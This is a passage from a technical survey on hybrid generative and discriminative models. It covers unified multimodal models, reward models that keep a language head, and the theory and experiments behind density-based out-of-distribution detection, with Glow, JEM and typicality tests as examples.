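| One, shared | Both tasks | 52.7 | 7.11 |
| Separate | Understanding only | 70.6 | – |
| Separate | Both tasks | 69.4 | 8.53 |

Adding generation lowered the score by 9.4 points with a shared encoder and by 1.2 points with separate encoders. But the shared encoder scored lower even without generation, so encoder quality explains part of the 16.7-point gap between the two joint models. The joint model with the shared encoder did produce better images.

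A year later, *TUNA* (2025) reported the opposite result with a different kind of shared encoder. When trained only on understanding, the shared and separate designs both scored 62.9 on SEED, another set of questions about images. Training them on generation as well raised the shared design's score to 66.5 and lowered the separate one's to 61.4. The shared design also followed prompts slightly better when generating images. These results show that the loss in Janus was not inevitable, although TUNA's encoder is only loosely shared. It runs a recognition encoder on the output of a pixel autoencoder, stacking the two kinds of encoder that Janus kept apart.

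By 2026, some researchers had simplified the visual input much further. Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch and found that a single recognition encoder, SigLIP 2, beat pixel autoencoders at both answering questions and generating. *Tuna-2* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removed the pretrained encoder and fed patches of raw pixels to the language model. It beat a version that kept SigLIP 2 on nine of twelve understanding benchmarks, tied on one and was competitive at generation. But according to *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026), current models increasingly give understanding and generation separate representations, and sometimes separate pathways inside the main network.

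Which layers the tasks share may matter more than the choice of encoder. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested this without any pretrained vision component in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. They compared three designs, which sent all inputs through one language model, all image data through a new branch, or only the images being generated through the new branch. The table's middle columns are scores on questions about text in images and about visual and spatial detail. HPSv3 estimates how much people would like the generated pictures.

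| Design | Training | Text in images | Visual detail | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | Separate models | 71.96 | 60.72 | 7.05 |
| Everything shared | Joint | 72.12 | 61.77 | 5.92 |
| Branch for all images | Separate models | 66.84 | 59.54 | 7.72 |
| Branch for all images | Joint | 62.11 | 57.49 | 7.97 |
| Branch for generated images | Joint | 72.09 | 62.38 | 7.90 |

In the fully shared network, joint training helped understanding but hurt generation. It did the opposite when all images had their own branch. The last design did well at both tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that the interference is not intrinsic to combining the tasks, and the reversal supports that conclusion. However, the last design also trained on an extra image-reconstruction task, and they did not compare it with single-task versions, so we can't tell whether joint training improved it or merely did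 no harm.

### What generation adds to understanding

A model can be good at both understanding and generation without either skill having helped it learn the other. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) measured transfer between the two by holding the data for one task at 50 billion tokens and adding up to 200 billion for the other. Adding understanding data clearly improved generation, but adding generation data left understanding about the same. Extra training alone can't easily explain the difference, since both experiments included it.

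A second experiment in the same study used computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed a colour or shape, such as yellow, from the question-answering data but left it in the image-generation data. The model learned to draw yellow objects but answered questions about them no better than a model that had never been trained on the colour. Yet when both models trained briefly on questions that included the missing colour or shape, the one that had learned to draw it learned faster. Its accuracy, averaged over that training, was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. This fits the probing results. Learning to generate builds features that are useful for recognition, but the network needs some labelled examples before it can use them.

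Direct transfer sometimes occurs. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) reports that models taught invented facts about fictional things through image generation could then use some of this knowledge in language. How much transferred varied with the model and the kind of fact.

What a network learns to generate seems to affect whether its understanding improves. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) fine-tuned a small unified model on understanding alone, and its score for following image prompts fell from 71.37 to 0.30. Adding ordinary image generation restored that skill but did not improve understanding. Adding depth-map generation raised the model's score on a test of spatial understanding from 59.00 to 60.39.

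In *UMM-JEPA*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) got a much larger gain by training a model to predict SigLIP 2 features, the same kind it uses to understand images. The model averaged 51.71 over 16 visual benchmarks, compared with 46.36 for a model trained only on understanding. Giving the understanding-only model the same additional data without the new objective changed little. But the shared network never learns to produce pixels, which is left to a separately pretrained generator attached afterwards. The gain is therefore evidence that learning to predict a recognition network's features helps understanding, and only in a loose sense evidence that learning to generate does.

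*CoRe* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of joint training from scratch. It learns one representation for images and one for captions, matches them to each other and generates both. A linear probe on the image representation was 73.48% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 72.34% for the same encoders trained only on matching, with the same data and number of steps. CoRe's generated images had an FID of 10.10, comparable to much larger generators. The slight gain in accuracy may not be due to joint training alone, because CoRe's image loss uses frozen DINOv2 to score how realistic its outputs look. Some of what DINOv2 learned may therefore have reached CoRe but not the baseline. Even so, with 383 million parameters and no pretrained encoder, the two objectives shared a representation without any measurable loss of overall recognition.

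### Does a language model that answers well also judge well?

A language model recognizes and generates by the same operation, predicting the next token. To classify a comment, it reads the comment and predicts a label. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues found a benefit only when models instead scored the comment given the label. They trained those models from scratch on one data set, so the result may not apply to large pretrained models. But it is a reason not to assume that a prompted language model is as robust as a generative classifier.

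Judging answers is a recognition task, and models that solve more problems also tend to judge answers better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured how often each of many models solved problems and how often it judged other models' solutions correctly. The correlation was 0.795 on competition mathematics, 0.708 on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 0.899 on programming. Larger models were also more reliable judges.

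These correlations are across models, and a larger model with better data would improve at both tasks even if the two skills were unrelated. For example, one model might solve 50% of problems and judge 60% of solutions correctly, while a stronger one scores 90% and 95%. Each model could still be no better at judging solutions to problems it can solve than to problems it can't. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests the connection more directly. For every question, it records whether the judge could answer the question itself and whether it judged another model's answer correctly, and it uses partial correlation to control for other influences. Only a link between the two on individual questions would suggest that the knowledge used to produce an answer also helps to check it.

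### Reward models that keep their language head

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. They usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the output layer that predicts words with one that produces a single score. They then train it on pairs of answers to give the answer people preferred a higher score, using a loss that does nothing to preserve its ability to write.

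*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trains a reward model that keeps the word-predicting layer beside the scoring layer. Both layers read the same internal features. A text-generation loss on the word-predicting layer is meant to stop the scoring loss from distorting those features, so that the reward model generalizes beyond its training data. This is one of the few hybrids in everyday language-model practice.

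One version of the added loss is ordinary training to produce good answers. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO). Without its optional reference model, the DPO loss for a prompt x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b is

−log σ(β log [π(a|x) / π(b|x)]),

where π is the probability the network gives to an answer, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Only the ratio of the two probabilities counts. Making both answers a thousand times less likely leaves the loss unchanged, just as adding a constant to every logit leaves a classifier's loss unchanged. The DPO version is thus closer to a second classification loss than to a generative objective, and if it generalized as well as the other version, the benefit could hardly come from learning to model text. To credit generation, one would need to see the ordinary text loss beat both DPO and a standard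 remedy for overfitting on unfamiliar prompts.

Both losses also take the prompt as given, so they train the network to model answers but not prompts. Even if a reward model becomes more accurate on unfamiliar prompts, it gains no new way to detect that a prompt is unfamiliar.

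## Theory: why a typicality score should expose failures, and what it cannot guarantee

A model of p(x) could provide the warning that such a reward model lacks. A classifier's measured accuracy applies only to inputs like its test data, which usually come from the same source as its training data. Training barely constrains its predictions on other inputs. Two networks that agree on every training image can label an unfamiliar image differently, so at least one of them is wrong. The density p(x) is high where training data were plentiful and low where they were scarce. A model that estimates p(x) well can therefore withhold its answer when the density is too low and pass the input to a person.

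*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) made this argument for industrial neural networks, whose users struggled to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors and tested a measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

Williams, Qazaz and colleagues gave the argument some mathematical support in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*. They studied regression models that are linear in fixed features and whose error bars reflect uncertainty about the weights. The error bars were much narrower near the training data. Where data were dense, the variance due to uncertain weights could be roughly inversely proportional to the density. A deep classifier learns its features, so this result supports the argument only by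 analogy.

### The rejection rule

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the argument into an explicit rule for their invertible hybrid:

reject x if p(x) < τ, where τ = (lowest density of any training input) − c.

The constant c adds some slack. For a rejected input, the model returns the class frequencies p(y) instead of p(y|x), which avoids the large log-loss of a confident error.

The threshold never rejects a training input. With 50,000 training images and no overfitting, it would reject at most about one in 50,000 new images from the same source. However, one corrupted training image with a very low density can lower the threshold so far that the rule almost never rejects anything. A common alternative is a threshold that rejects a fixed share of held-out familiar data, such as 5%.

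The invertible hybrid computes the density and the prediction in one pass, so the rule takes little compute to apply. Sharing a network might also make the score more relevant, because the density depends on the same features as the prediction. A separate density model could respond to details that the classifier ignores, or miss changes in the features that the classifier uses.

### When rejection makes failures visible

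A score exposes failures only if errors are much more common among the inputs it flags than among the rest, and if it does not flag too many inputs that the classifier gets right. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier still answers.

Suppose a classifier receives 9,000 familiar inputs and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and mislabels 4% of the familiar ones. A typicality score flags 5% of the familiar inputs and 90% of the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 1,350 flagged inputs. Within each group, the flags are unrelated to the errors. The table compares this case with random flagging and with a case where the unfamiliar inputs are easy to classify.

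| Case | Coverage | Error before rejection | Error on accepted inputs | Error on flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs are hard (60% error) | 86.5% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 41.3% |
| The same inputs, flagged at random | 86.5% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs are easy (4% error) | 86.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

In the first case, rejection halves the error rate. In the third, rejection only reduces coverage, although the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs would be the same. This AUROC therefore can't establish that a score exposes failures.

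Even in the first case, the classifier would have classified 59% of the flagged inputs correctly, and most of the remaining errors are on familiar inputs. The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If they made up 1% of the total instead of 10%, the error rate among flagged inputs would fall from 41% to 13%.

### The densest input may be one that never occurs

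A threshold on density treats the densest inputs as the safest. This is misleading in high dimensions. Consider a standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 independent coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has. Its log density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² averages 3,072 and samples lie about 55 from the centre. This distance has a standard deviation of only 0.7. The log density at the centre is 1,536 nats (natural-log units) higher than at a typical sample, but samples practically never fall near the centre because there is so little volume there.

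*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, so the rejection rule would accept it, even though samples from the Gaussian never look like it.

They propose testing whether inputs belong to the typical set, where nearly all samples fall. A single input is typical if its −log p(x) is within a small margin of the average, which is the entropy. In the Gaussian example, the typical set is a thin shell of radius 55. Their test compares the average −log p(x) of a batch of one or more inputs with the average on the training data. To set the threshold for this difference, they draw many batches from held-out familiar data and choose a value that only about 1% of them exceed. The test therefore flags unusually high densities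 as well as unusually low ones.

The test still reduces each input to one number. A point with one coordinate at 55.4 and all the others at zero has exactly the typical density, although a sample would never contain such a coordinate. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can fail if the other distribution's typical set lies inside the model's. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also points out that it is hard to extend the definition of the typical set beyond simple cases, such as independent coordinates, and keep the property that samples concentrate in it.

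The same arithmetic weakens the case for sharing features. An invertible hybrid's features are meant to follow a Gaussian like this one, whose log density varies between samples with a standard deviation of 39 nats. If the one feature that decides the label moves from its mean to six standard deviations away, the log density falls by 18 nats, well within the normal variation. If every feature shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, it falls by about 138 nats. The score can therefore miss a large change in one feature that reverses the prediction, but flag small changes to all features that leave the prediction the same.

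Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, describe a related problem. For data from another distribution Q,

average log p(x) = −KL(Q to the model) − entropy of Q.

The KL term lowers the average log density of data that differ from the model's distribution, but low entropy can raise it by more. If Q is the same Gaussian with half the spread in every coordinate, the KL divergence is 977 nats, but the entropy is 2,129 nats lower. Data from Q therefore have a log density 1,152 nats higher, on average, than data from the model's own distribution. The model is perfect in this example, so better training would not help. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer this as an explanation for the high densities that trained models assign to simpler images.

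### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

A density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how we describe the input. In the introduction's bell-curve example, x = 6 had a density about 300,000 times lower than an ordinary input. Suppose we replace every x with its percentile, the share of the distribution below it. This loses no information, and a classifier can be just as accurate. But percentiles are uniformly distributed, so x = 6 now has the same density as every other input. The typicality test can't flag it either, because every input's log density equals the average.

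Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove a much more general result. For almost any positive score s(x), even one that ranks anomalies above normal inputs, an invertible change to a single coordinate can make the density equal to s(x) everywhere. The new coordinate is the integral of p/s along the old one, where p is the original density. This stretches the space where p is larger than s and compresses it where p is smaller.

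Knowing that a flow's features follow a Gaussian isn't enough to determine which images lie in the Gaussian's dense region. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even pixel values, which may seem a natural choice of coordinates, result from arbitrary decisions about cameras, processing and image size. They also construct an example in ordinary colour values to show that a detector can fail without coordinates chosen to defeat it. Almost all the pixels in the example are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours with a volume of 1,000. About one in a thousand is white, and the white pixels occupy a volume of 1, so the two groups have the same density. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities match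 only if the share is 1/1001.) One pixel in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, with a density ten times lower. A perfect density model flags the grey pixels, which are hard to tell from black, and accepts the white ones, which stand out.

In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022), a similar change of variables leaves the normal events with no low-density region to search for anomalies.

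A ratio of two densities avoids this dependence, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Detection also requires such a ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from another distribution are proportional to p(x|OOD)/p(x), so p(x) alone is not enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model whose curve is centred far to the left fits the familiar data terribly but gives 0.92, the best possible value, because its density falls as x increases throughout the range of the data.

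A ratio has a drawback, because someone has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop had already interpreted the plain density threshold as a ratio with a uniform second density. Using the plain threshold therefore also involves a guess, that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem list better-informed choices, including a model of randomly altered training images, a model of millions of unrelated images and a standard image compressor. They show that the entropy of the incoming data also cancels, on average, in such a ratio.

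Other defenders of density blame inaccurate models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report an argument by Zhang and colleagues that two image collections such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably don't overlap at all, so a perfect model of one would give images from the other a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes the distributions overlap. This is true but doesn't fully answer the argument. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and an image is at a distance of 10 from the nearest familiar one, that distance lowers its log density by about 500,000 nats. A perfect density in pixel coordinates could therefore still be an excellent detector for such pairs. The theorems rule out a general guarantee without showing that density must fail on photographs.

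### A near-perfect model with confident, high-density errors

A generative classifier's confident errors need not have low density, even if its joint distribution is almost exactly right. Fetaya and colleagues show this with an example built from a ball and two shells around the same centre. The version below uses 3,072 dimensions and two equally common classes. The table shows how much of each class lies in each region.

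| Region (distance from the centre) | Class 0, data | Class 0, model | Class 1, data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner ball (0 to 1) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19 trillion | 1 in a million |
| Thin shell (1 to 1.01) | nearly all | nearly all | none |
| Far shell (2 to 3) | none | none | nearly all |

The model matches the true distribution of class 1 exactly. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. Volume grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius, so the thin shell has about 19 trillion times the volume of the inner ball and receives almost all the probability. The model therefore assigns class 0 far too little probability in the inner ball. Its log-density for each class 0 input there is about 24 nats too low, but such inputs are so rare that the total divergence is only 0.016 bits and the model is 99.95% accurate.

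In the inner ball, 99.9% of the data belong to class 0, but the model favours class 1 by about 19 million to one. The model correctly predicts class 0 for inputs in the thin shell, but moving one of them inwards by at most 0.01 puts it in the inner ball. Its most likely true class is still 0, but the model now confidently predicts class 1. The model also assigns it a density about 19 million times higher than before, so a rule that rejects low-density inputs will not catch the error. An attacker can do this to nearly half of all inputs.

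The example depends on high dimensions, where a region can contain almost none of the data but be a tiny step away from a large share of it. Maximum likelihood penalises an error in proportion to how much data it affects, regardless of how much lies nearby.

This model errs on only one in 2,000 ordinary inputs. The failure requires an attacker, or a shift that happens to push inputs inwards. Fetaya and colleagues note that their construction depends on the geometry of the data, and photographs of cats and dogs may not be arranged this way. A better model of the same data would also remove the error, but this model's divergence of 0.016 bits is already extremely small.

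### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The bell-curve example contains a simpler failure. Density is highest at x = 0, where the classifier is right only half the time because the two classes overlap. A density threshold cannot flag errors there without also flagging every other input.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge a safety monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions, not by whether it recognises unfamiliar data. It calls rejecting wrong predictions "out-of-model-scope detection". *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and points out that classifiers mislabel some of their own training data, which is in-distribution by definition.

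The two tasks also come apart when unfamiliar inputs are easy. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) justifies OOD detection on the ground that "a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set". This is true of new categories, but too strong for changes in appearance. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured a classifier's accuracy:

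| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

A monitor that correctly recognised every image at factor 2 as altered would discard about four right answers for every wrong one. At factor 4, the same monitor would be useful. The right threshold depends on how well the classifier handles the altered images, so it cannot be set from the images alone. A slight change of lighting could make every image untypical without causing any new errors. Li, Lu and colleagues add that engineers design classifiers to ignore such changes, so using the classifiers' predictions to detect them works against the design.

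A shift in the mixture of subgroups causes the opposite problem. Suppose 95% of the training data come from a group on which the classifier is 97% accurate, and 5% from a group on which it is 40% accurate. Overall accuracy is about 94%, but it falls to 68.5% if the two groups are equally common in use, even though every input still looks like something in the training data.

Any typicality score can give only limited help here. If the threshold flags 1% of the training distribution, it can flag at most a fifth of the smaller group, which makes up 5% of that distribution. At least 80% of the group will pass, however good the density model is. In general, a threshold that flags a share α of the training distribution can flag at most α/s of a subgroup that makes up a share s of it.

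Using the density under the predicted label, p(x|y), doesn't solve the problem either, because the label barely changes an image's density. Fetaya and colleagues compared each test image's log density under the correct label with its log density under the most likely wrong one, and found that the difference was much smaller than the ordinary variation in log density between images.

These objections matter less when the main danger is a new category, because rejecting an input from that category never discards a correct prediction, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge. Errors on familiar inputs remain, but a hybrid can use its label probabilities to catch some of them. It could reject x = 6 because the density is low and x = 0 because the classes are equally likely. Using both signals is a better argument for a hybrid than the density threshold alone, but it still misses confident errors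 on ordinary-looking inputs, such as many of those in a neglected subgroup.

A generative model can also help someone understand why an image was flagged. In *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, generative models located the anomalies that had made a separate model fail to outline the liver correctly. According to the paper, feature-based detectors catch such failures accurately and efficiently. It proposes using a generative model afterwards to show which part of the scan was unusual. That use doesn't require the density to rank whole images correctly, or the two models to share a network.

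## Experiments: whether learned densities flag unfamiliar inputs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and found that it gave higher densities to SVHN's pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The flow needed 3.46 bits per dimension for the new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the SVHN images, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. A rule that rejects low-density images as unfamiliar would therefore reject the CIFAR-10 photographs first.

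A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher density to MNIST digits, at 1.83 bits per dimension compared with 2.96 for the clothing (fewer bits mean higher density). An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder (VAE) ranked both pairs of datasets in the same wrong order. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows made almost no difference, and stopping training earlier would not have helped. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

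The failure occurs in only one direction. A flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower density, as it should, so rejecting high-density images instead would fix one case and break the other. In their later paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues point out that samples from the CIFAR-10 flow never look like house numbers, even though the flow gives house numbers a high density.

### Why simple images get high densities

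A flow's log density has two terms, one for the density of the features and one for the determinant. SVHN images scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the first but much higher on the second. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every image. SVHN images still had the higher density, so the determinant can't fully explain the result.

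They then approximated the log density around the average image with a quadratic function. The two data sets have similar average images, so the difference between them depends mainly on their spread:

average log p(SVHN) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ ½ trace[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)].

Here Σ is the covariance of a data set's pixels, and H contains the second derivatives of the log density at the average image. For the flow with a constant determinant, the right side becomes

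(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / (2s²).

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels. s² is the variance of the feature distribution, and the values of a depend on the network's weights. Since these values are squared, the result is positive for practically any weights. The density falls in every direction from the average image, and SVHN's house numbers are closer to that image than CIFAR-10's photographs are.

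This account correctly predicts that fading an image towards mid-grey, which reduces its variance, raises its density. But it explains the direction of the failure better than its size. The average house number was 3,300 bits above the average photograph in log density. If the model were a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, even its densest point would be only 1,536 nats, or about 2,200 bits, above the average photograph.

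Other explanations focus on how easy an image is to predict. In work reviewed by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows learn generic image features, and Schirrmeister and colleagues found that low-level features dominate the likelihood. For example, a model that has learned that neighbouring pixels usually match will predict a smooth house number better than a furry cat. Serrà and colleagues attribute the failure to image complexity, which they measure with standard image compressors such as PNG.

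Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who attribute the failure to the low entropy of simple data, also show when a failure on average becomes a failure on most individual images. For pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the unfamiliar image's log density minus the familiar one's. If μ is positive, then by Chebyshev's inequality the unfamiliar image has the higher density in at least a share 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. When μ = 4σ, that share is at least 93%.

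Another explanation is that images have low-dimensional structure, varying a lot in some directions and very little in others. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that flows can give unfamiliar data a high likelihood if the data lie near the peak in the low-variance directions, which dominate the likelihood. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conjecture that models restricted to a low-dimensional surface may be less prone to this. They cite one such flow, trained on clothing, that correctly gave MNIST digits a lower likelihood.

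These explanations overlap, because smooth images tend to have low variance, compress well and come from low-entropy distributions. The main practical disagreement is whether a better density model would solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues found that the models with the worst likelihoods were poor detectors, but detection did not improve steadily as likelihood improved. A diffusion transformer, scored by its denoising loss, failed badly at detecting images of textures.

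### What the hybrids detected

The invertible hybrid appears to avoid the failure, but Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10, a direction in which an ordinary flow also succeeds. With a density weight of 1/D, the hybrid needed 2.40 bits per dimension for SVHN and 6.16 for CIFAR-10, and the two sets of densities were clearly separated. The experiment shows that a classification objective can leave a useful density intact, but it doesn't show that the objective repairs a bad one. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their rejection rule may fail in other settings.

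A hybrid trained on MNIST digits was also tested on letters. No digit is the right label for a letter, so the log-loss measures only misplaced confidence. It was 29.27 for the pure classifier and 2.30 for the hybrid with a density weight of 1/D. Giving all ten digits equal probability also produces a log-loss of 2.30, so the rule must have rejected nearly every letter. The SVHN hybrid with the same weight still had a log-loss of 4.23 on CIFAR-10 images, so some overconfidence remained despite the clear separation in density. One possible reason is that the threshold is sensitive to outliers in the training set.

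The most realistic test used flight delays. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a hybrid on 5 million flights and tested it on the next 100,000, whose distribution differs slightly. The test flights had lower densities overall, so the densities reflected the shift. The hybrid's root mean squared error was slightly worse than the best published result (40.46 compared with 38.38), but its log-loss was much better (5.07 compared with 6.91). They believe detecting the shift explains the better log-loss. However, their model also predicted a separate variance for each flight, which could have produced much of the gain, and they report no comparison without the density term.

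Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM in the harder direction, training it on CIFAR-10. Besides the density and the highest label probability, they tried a new score:

s(x) = −‖∂ log p(x) / ∂x‖.

The idea behind this score is that an isolated point of high density has steep slopes around it, while the typical set should be flatter. The unknown normalising constant disappears from the gradient. However, it would fail in the Gaussian example from the theory section, because the gradient is zero at the untypical centre, which would get the best possible score.

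The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. The blends are mixtures of CIFAR-10 images.

| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Glow given labels, density | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| JEM, gradient score | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| JEM, highest label probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
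| Plain classifier, highest label probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

JEM's density detected unfamiliar inputs much better than Glow's, but JEM's label probability did better still in every column. The plain classifier was the best detector of SVHN, while JEM's label probability was slightly better than the plain classifier on CIFAR-100 and much better on CelebA. If generative training helped on CelebA, it did so at least partly by changing the classifier's confidence, and a user could get that benefit without the density.

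JEM's two outputs failed on different inputs. Its density separated uniform noise perfectly, while its label probability scored 0.41, worse than guessing. On black images, the label probability scored 0.84 and the density 0.51. This gives some support for using both signals together, but the plain classifier's label probability alone scored 0.97 on the noise and 0.99 on the black images.

### Blended photographs and busy backgrounds

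Fetaya and colleagues tested their class-conditional flows on inputs that are unfamiliar by construction. They took two correctly classified images from different classes and blended them pixel by pixel:

blend = a · (second image) + (1 − a) · (first image),

with 100 values of a between 0 and 1. Halfway along, a cat and a truck look like a double exposure, which a good detector should reject.

The detector worked on MNIST. The density dropped between the two digits, and every blend along the path passed as real for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed for all 1,179 pairs. The threshold was not especially lenient, since it rejected 21.4% of real test images, but Fetaya and colleagues had chosen pairs in which both original images passed.

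A density model as simple as a Gaussian would produce the same result. Its log density is concave, so any point on the line between two accepted points is also accepted. Blending also reduces contrast. If two images vary independently around the same average, their half-and-half blend has half the pixel variance, and the greying experiment showed that lower variance raises the density.

An attacker can exploit these paths. The boundary attack starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the target image while keeping the wrong label. Fetaya and colleagues modified it to also avoid images below the density threshold. Within the distance they allowed, it succeeded on 100% of the CIFAR-10 images they attacked and on none of the MNIST digits. A gradient-based attack modified for the same purpose succeeded on only 3% to 6% of the CIFAR-10 images.

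To find out why the two data sets behaved differently, they repeated the test on the theory section's MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 backgrounds, where most of the information in each image is unrelated to the label. The detector failed as it had on CIFAR-10, because the blends no longer stood out as unlikely. The classes were still simple digits, so detail unrelated to the label is enough to cause the failure, even without classes as complex as CIFAR-10's.

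Fetaya and colleagues also blurred the backgrounds to vary the amount of detail. The flow needed 1.67 bits per dimension with heavy blur and 3.30 with light blur, and its accuracy was 99% with both. They report the blending test only for the unblurred version, so we don't know how much background detail makes the detector fail.

### Typicality tests, ratios and complexity corrections

A typicality test also rejects unusually high densities, so it should catch the house numbers. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) both compare it with other detectors on the 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table shows AUROC from *DUO*. The first three columns are for models trained on CIFAR-10, and the last is the average over all 12 pairs.

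| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.469 | 0.701 |
| Density of states | 0.752 | 0.504 | 0.456 | 0.693 |
| WAIC | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.698 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 0.584 |
| Diffusion likelihood, corrected for complexity | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.576 |
| DDPM-OOD (reconstruction error) | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.642 | 0.817 |
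| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.897 |

The typicality test corrected the worst of the SVHN failure but performed close to chance on CIFAR-100 and CelebA. It can't separate data sets whose log densities have nearly the same distribution. WAIC, a score computed from an ensemble of generative models, gave similar results.

Density of states estimation measures how typical an input is on several statistics at once. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies it to brain recordings, using the log-likelihood, the log density of the features and the log-determinant. This is a sensible response to the Glow result, where adding a slightly low term to a very high one hid the difference between them. On the image pairs, though, density of states estimation did no better on average than the typicality test.

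*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) takes the idea further by running an input backwards through a flow and testing whether the result looks like a sample of Gaussian noise. This test could catch the theory section's example of a point that has exactly the typical density but consists of one huge coordinate and zeros everywhere else. It also works on single inputs, while the original typicality test gets much of its power from testing inputs in batches.

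The likelihood ratios from the theory section need a second model, and Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction uses an image compressor. Suppose the compressor needs 5.5 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.5 for house numbers. Glow needs 3.46 and 2.39, which is about 2.0 fewer bits per dimension for the photographs but only 1.1 fewer for the house numbers, so the correction correctly ranks the photographs as more familiar.

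The complexity correction did not help in the comparison above. The uncorrected diffusion likelihood performed close to chance on SVHN, while Glow's was strongly reversed, so there may have been little complexity bias to remove. The result is therefore little evidence about the correction's value for flows. Neither *EigenScore* nor *DUO* includes a ratio with a learned second model, so it is unclear how that repair compares with the newer ones.

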